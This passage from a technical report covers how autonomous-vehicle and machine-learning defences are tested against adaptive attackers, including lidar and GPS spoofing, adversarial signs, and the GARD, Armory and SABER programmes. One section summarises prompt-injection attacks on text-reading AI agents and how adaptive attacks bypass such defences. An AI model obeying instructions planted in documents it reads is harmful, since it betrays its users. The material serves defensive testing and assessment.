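These trials weaken the argument that laser attacks should get a low feasibility rating because nobody could keep the beam on a moving lidar. But the site was straight and flat, the attackers knew the height of the lidar, and their purpose-built aiming system would add points for equipment, which lower the feasibility rating.

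*SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first real-world spoofing attack on a robot's lidar localization over a long journey. The attacker looks for places where the robot's scan matching is easiest to mislead. City streets and building interiors had offered some protection because their many distinctive features make scans easier to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found that false points that change over time succeed there much more often. They also report that a comparison with the robot's own motion sensors accurately detects the attack and reduces the resulting drift.

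### Traffic signs in production cars

Tests of traffic-sign recognition provide the most direct evidence for cars already on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving, and the attackers had no access to the car's software.

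*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) then tested published attacks on a wider range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested. An attack's success against an academic model or one manufacturer's car is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work against another.

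One likely reason is spatial memorization, which is common in these products. The system remembers a sign at its location and does not have to detect it again in every frame. If a car approaches a sign over 40 frames and its system remembers any sign it detects even once, an attacker must keep a real sign hidden in all 40 frames but needs a false sign to be detected in only one.

| Attack | Success in each frame | Success over 40 frames |
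|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | 95% | 13% |
| Show a false sign | 5% | 87% |

The example makes hiding a sign look harder than it is because it treats frames as independent. A detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A system may also require several detections before it accepts a sign. Even so, the frame-by-frame figures would rank these two attacks in the wrong order. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* therefore proposes new measures of success that account for the system's memory.

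### Four ways to model an attack

A test can introduce false data in several ways, each of which simplifies some part of the attack.

| Method | Precision | Timing | Vehicle's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing recorded data | False data appear exactly where the tester puts them | The attack starts on the intended frame and never slips | None, because the recorded journey continues unchanged |
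| Altering a simulator's sensor output | Depends on the tester's model of the attack | Simulated time can hide processing delays | The simulated vehicle reacts, perhaps with unrealistic brakes or tyres |
| Hardware in the loop | Real electronics respond, but the signal often comes from a cable or a fixed source | Realistic for the hardware included | Simulated |
| Closed-track trial | Includes real aiming errors, but the site may suit the attacker | Real | Real, but usually slow and in few runs |

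Editing recorded data is the cheapest method. Zhang and colleagues used it for three new attacks on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. In one, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and a detector that combines camera and lidar missed a car 10 m ahead. In another, they changed an object's label from car to motorcycle for half a second, which made the tracker discard the car's history. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's position made the prediction software forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

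These experiments show what would happen if an attacker caused such an error, but not whether an attacker could cause it. They also don't show how the car's reaction would affect the attack over the next few seconds, because the car in a recording drives on as before. A real car that braked for a false obstacle would approach it more slowly than the attacker had planned, so the attacker would have to adjust the signal.

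A simulator can include that reaction. Shen, Wang and colleagues built one called PASS, which lets a tester change the data passing from the simulated sensors to the driving software. To check its realism, they compared detections of the ShapeShifter sign in the simulator with those from 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient for research of this kind.

Correlation only measures whether two sets of results rise and fall together. A simulator that always detected the sign 20 percentage points more often than a real camera could still have a correlation of 1. The comparison also covered detection of one sign, not braking. It supports using the simulator to find which conditions favour an attack, but provides weaker support for any particular success rate.

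A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real sensors or vehicle computers to a simulated world that responds to their commands. Playing recorded road footage to a real camera is only a partial test. It includes the camera's real exposure control and processing delay, but the footage does not change in response to the camera's output. In a complete test, the simulator would redraw the road after every braking or steering command. Even then, a laser fixed to a laboratory bench would not reproduce the difficulty of tracking a lidar on a passing car.

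Only a track trial includes that difficulty, but it produces little data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues made four passes at each speed. If the lidar produced ten frames a second, four passes at 60 km/h would give about 24 frames for each 10 m of road, so a success rate of 96% could mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one of them. Frames from the same pass are also not independent. An attack that worked on half of all passes would still have a one in sixteen chance of succeeding on all four.

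Shen, Wang and colleagues recommend doing most of the testing in simulation and using real vehicles to make the simulation more accurate. For a lidar attack, a team could measure on a track how many false points arrive at each distance and how much they scatter. It could then run thousands of simulated approaches with those values instead of a fixed 200 points, and repeat some of the most dangerous ones on the track. The measurements would have to come from the lidar model used in the finished car, since assumptions based on the VLP-16 failed on all eight newer models.

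## What a passed test shows about an attacker who adapts

A car can get through 300 spoofing trials without a dangerous movement and still be vulnerable. If an attack causes a failure with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

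Short tests support much weaker conclusions. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues made four track passes at each speed in their laser experiments. If a better-protected car got through four such passes safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

The trials also have to be independent, and camera frames from the same approach to a sign are not. If the question is whether the car stops, 300 such frames are a single trial, and one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

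Finally, the limit applies to a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### When the attacker picks the attack

Suppose a test suite samples four types of attack equally, and the car's failure rates against them are 0, 0, 0 and 8%. The average is 2%, which is the success rate of an attacker who chooses among the four at random. An attacker who always picks the fourth type succeeds 8% of the time.

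A small suite can miss the weakness. With ten trials of each type, this car has a 43% chance of passing all 40. The testers would then calculate an upper limit of about 7% on the attacker's success rate, which is actually 8%.

The remedy is to calculate the limit for each type separately. If a car passes 300 trials split equally among four types, it has passed only 75 of each type, so the limit against an attacker who chooses the type is about 4%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials of each type, or 1,200 in all.

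No number of trials gives a limit for a type of attack that the suite leaves out. Zhang and colleagues identified 12 attack vectors that earlier research had overlooked, so a suite that covered all of that research would have missed them. A suite can also include the right type of attack but carry it out badly. For example, random false GPS positions rarely drove Apollo off the road, but the attack that Shen, Won and colleagues designed for the same input nearly always did.

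### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Researchers who defend neural networks had to learn to test against adaptive attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images. They defeated all ten by changing the attack's goal to finding an image that would fool both the network and the detector.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a common reason why defences looked stronger than they were. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how to change the input slightly to increase the network's error. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness, so the standard attack failed even though the network was almost as easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks that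 worked around it defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

By 2020 designers knew that they should test against adaptive attackers, but they often did it poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had attempted such tests. They concluded that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack, because it needs careful tuning to the particular defence. A fixed test suite therefore cannot replace people who try to break the specific system being tested.

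An attacker can know the network without knowing the defence. *ATHENA* (2020), which combines many weak defences into one, tests against three attackers. The weakest knows the network exactly but is unaware of any defence. The next knows that a defence exists but not how it works, and the strongest knows everything. Testing against the weakest attacker is useful mainly for rejecting bad defences, since a defence that fails this test will also fail the harder ones.

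*DAFAR* (2021) instead mainly assumes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, arguing that confidentiality and product packaging make full knowledge hard to get. That may be reasonable for software on a company's own servers, but it is less convincing for a car part that anyone can buy and take apart. Pulse fingerprinting on lidars, for example, largely stopped ordinary laser removal attacks but not a version adapted to the lidar's scan.

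Testers can run simple checks on their own attack. It should succeed with the defence switched off, because otherwise a pass shows nothing about the defence. Athalye and colleagues also recommend checking that success does not fall when the attacker gets a larger budget. For the innovation gate in the first worked example, an attacker allowed to falsify a reading by up to 10 m can still choose 2.7 m, so if the attack does worse with the larger budget, the tester has searched badly.

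The most recent work of this kind concerns software agents that read text. Attackers hide instructions in the documents or databases these agents read, much as a false sign can carry instructions to a robot. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against such instructions.

Newer defences do better in their designers' own tests. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports a test of one against an attacker who could read the conversation between user and agent and alter the database to suit it. With an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, attacks succeeded 88.87% of the time without the defence and 3.65% with it, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%. A rival filter cut attack success to 5.57%, but success on ordinary tasks dropped to 55.13%, so the two defences would look similar if compared only on attack success. However,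 this attacker adapts to the conversation, which is different from adapting to the defence.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) varies how much the attacker knows about the defence. The designers used several AI models as attackers and told them the general architecture, then the exact model and prompt structure, and finally the full list of requests that the defence allows. Knowing the exact model did not help an attacker who already knew there was a guardrail. Knowing the list helped most, but the defence still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model. It blocked at least 90% in the other cases.

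These rates are for single attacks. If 15% get through and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. A real attacker would not refuse, so the test may have underestimated what one could do.

### GARD and Armory fix the attacker in advance

If every team designs its own attacks, nobody can compare the results. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to solve this with a four-year programme announced in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). Some teams would build defences for machine learning and a separate team would build the platform for testing them, with no organization allowed to do both.

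Each GARD scenario had its own threat model, which limited both attack and defence. Besides white-box attackers, DARPA described black-box attackers, who can send the network inputs and observe its outputs, and blind attackers, who know little and cannot query the network. DARPA also objected that existing attacks often assumed unlimited resources, so it required teams to measure the time and computing their algorithms used.

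GARD's main score was

(M − P) / (N − P)

where N is the system's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack without a defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the defence. A score of 1 means that the defence restores everything the attack took away. For images, DARPA's target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the third.

The score depends heavily on the attack. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack, and a defence raises its accuracy under attack to 66%. The score is 0.7. If an attacker who has studied the defence brings that accuracy down to 20%, the same defence scores about 0.13.

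GARD used only published attacks, and DARPA did not allow teams to develop new ones for their research. This made the tests repeatable and avoided paying people to develop attacks on ordinary software. But a new defence has no published attacks designed against it, so it could score well simply because nobody has tried to break it yet. The testing team could partly address this by adapting published attacks to each scenario and adding new ones as they were published.

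DARPA (2021) made the test platform, Armory, publicly available. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, each scenario lists the attacker's objectives and operating environment, and some also list his capabilities and resources. In one scenario, the attacker tries to confuse software that tracks pedestrians in simulated street video. He may place a patterned patch over a green area in the scene. The green area determines the patch's size and shape, and the pattern must stay the same in every frame, but he does not have to calculate it in real time.

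Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives results for this tracker on a test set of 20, using a score from 0 to 1.

| Condition | No defence | Compressed video as a defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Weaker attack | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Stronger attack | 0.32 | No result |

A tester who ran only the weaker attack would have thought the undefended tracker fairly robust. The defence, compression, harmed the tracker more than that attack did, so it scores −2 by GARD's formula. The result a buyer would most want, for the defence against the stronger attack, is missing.

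In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, which tests software that follows a single pedestrian, an attack reduced the overlap between the tracked and true positions from 0.55 to 0.14 on the development videos. With compression as a defence, the overlap under attack was 0.19. The defence did no harm here, but it scores only 0.12 on GARD's formula.

### SABER starts with the attackers

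DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down that fiscal year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. A later DARPA programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), funds attackers instead of defences. It plans exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks autonomous ground vehicles and then drones in realistic conditions.

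According to DARPA, earlier research usually gave attackers direct access to a model's inputs and internal values. DARPA treats those results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve, and considers it an open question how close an attacker could get in practice. SABER's red team receives no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. It has to gain access itself and cope with glare, weather and a moving target.

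Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments over nine months. The first uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline, and the red team can improve its methods before the next. This resembles a real adaptive attacker more closely than a fixed set of recordings does. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which contains DARPA's answers to bidders, adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and test how noticeable attacks are. The red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA sets no limit on computing but will measure how much the team uses.

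SABER scores the red team by

1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are weights. A higher score means a more effective red team.

With each weight set to one third, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed and rates 0.2 for both time and cost scores 3.3. An attack that cuts the speed by 90% but rates 0.9 for time and 0.8 for cost scores only 1.7. The formula suits a commander who wants to know what an enemy could do cheaply. A safety engineer would need the three measurements separately, because the second attack does much more harm and an enemy with enough money might well choose it.

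Those measurements could also help with attack feasibility ratings, which currently depend on analysts' estimates of time and equipment. If a red team records how long an attack took, analysts can use that time instead of an estimate, although a well-funded military team may be faster than most attackers.

SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records a contract with BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, puts the contract's value at $3.9 million. Participants in the exercises need security clearance, and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish, so civilian manufacturers may learn little from the results. The programme also doesn't include improving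 the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share its findings with the teams that run the vehicles.

### Three ways to decide what the attacker can do

GARD's white-box scenarios assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system, while SABER is meant to find out what a real attack team can do. Manufacturers can also rate attacks by the effort they take, or copy attacks seen in the field.

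| Attacker | What a pass supports | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: knows the system and defence, and acts as well as possible within stated limits | A claim about less capable attackers within the same limits | Skilled people who design attacks for each new defence, and perhaps countermeasures that nobody needs | The testers miss the best attack, or the limits are too low |
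| Feasibility-rated: has the time, skill and equipment that analysts consider plausible | A decision about which attacks to test and fix first | Analysts' time, and a new rating whenever attacks become easier | Analysts disagree, or a published method makes a hard attack easy |
| Field-derived: does what attackers have done in recorded incidents | A claim about conditions that vehicles already meet | Data from many vehicles over a long period | The records leave out covert attacks and anything new |

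Critics of worst-case testing argue that it can make a system look more dangerous than it is. According to the US research organization RAND, Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that many threat models in this field were unrealistic or contrived. *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* gives an example. Two standard attacks on a simulated car's camera images caused collisions in over 95% of motorway runs, compared with 3% without an attack. But even the most efficient attacks would have to run at least 60 times faster to work in real time on a real car.

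This is a good reason not to treat 95% as the risk on a road, but a weaker reason to drop the test, since an attacker who prepares a sticker or a printed object at home has no such time limit. Computers and methods also improve during the years a car is in use.

Worst-case testing is therefore most useful for judging a defence, and field data is most useful for deciding which ordinary conditions every vehicle must survive. An operator near a war zone can know that its receivers will face long periods of crude spoofing, even without an estimate of the attacker's skill. Ratings are best for setting priorities and are poor evidence that an attack will not happen.

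### The attacker's place in an assurance case

Each step from claim to evidence in an assurance case may depend on assumptions, and for spoofing the most important ones are usually about the attacker. A simplified case for a car with a lidar might run as follows:

1. The claim is that false lidar points will not make the car brake dangerously.
2. The argument is that a plausibility check rejects false objects before they reach the planner.
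3. The assumption is that an attacker can add at most 200 points.
4. The evidence is a set of 300 independent trials, with up to 200 points each, in which the car never braked dangerously.

The trials support the claim only if the assumed limit of 200 points holds. That limit came from one laboratory's equipment in 2020, and researchers have since injected about five times as many points into a different lidar on a moving vehicle. The 300 trials would still be valid, but they would no longer support the claim for a car with that lidar. If the assumption appears only in an appendix to the test report, the people responsible for the claim may never notice that it no longer holds.

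Each assumption therefore needs an owner, a source and a condition that would prompt a review. For the 200-point limit, the condition could be any credible measurement of more than 200 spoofed points on the same or a similar lidar. The team would then repeat the tests with the new limit, add a defence or narrow the claim.

Field data can also give reason to revisit an assumption. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to monitor attacks on their vehicles and report to the approval authority at least once a year. UL 4600 goes further by linking claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that call a claim into question if crossed.

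Suppose a robotaxi operator assumes that spoofing lasting more than ten minutes affects fewer than one trip in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30,000 independent trips without such an event to support that assumption. If three events occur in the first 5,000 trips, the assumption is probably wrong, because a rate of one in 10,000 would produce three or more events only about 1.4% of the time. This calculation treats the trips as independent, but one transmitter could have affected all three. The operator should still reopen the case, since a transmitter that reaches three taxis at once may be worse than three separate events.

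Monitoring can reveal only what the vehicle records. A covert attack may never trigger an alarm, so the logs should also include weaker signs, such as a steady bias in the innovations or a growing gap between the estimated position and the lane markings. Without these records, a year without alarms may mean only that the attacks went undetected. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that a finite assessment cannot rule out an attacker who waits until the system is approved before acting.

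### What a test report should state about its attacker

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, among other things. Gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, fall between white-box and black-box attackers. Capabilities include control over the training data, the model, its source code or the data it receives in use, and the ability to send it queries.

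Most sensor spoofing counts as control over the data in use. That category is too broad for a test report, because it covers both a laser that adds 60 points from the roadside and an attacker on the data link who can replace every reading. A useful report would also need to state:

- the attacker's goal, and whether success means a false detection or a dangerous movement of the vehicle
- what he knows about the sensors, software, defence and test, and whether he had a copy of the system to practise on
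- where he is, how he reaches the sensor, and how fast the vehicle is moving
- how many sensors or vehicles he controls, and the largest false signal he can produce, with the measurement behind each limit
- how long he has to prepare, how long each attack lasts and how many times he may try
- whether he can react during an attack and learn from one attempt to the next
- who designed the attacks, how long they spent trying to break this particular defence, and whether the attacks work with the defence switched off
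- the number of independent trials and failures for each type of attack, and how often the defence rejects genuine readings
- what the tests left out, such as jamming, staged scenes or access to the data link, and what would make the team test again

A manufacturer that now calls its car "resistant to GPS spoofing" would have to be more specific. It might report that none of 300 independent two-minute attacks pushed the car more than 0.9 m sideways, and that the attackers knew the filter, followed the car closely, and spoofed GPS but never interfered with the lidar or the map.
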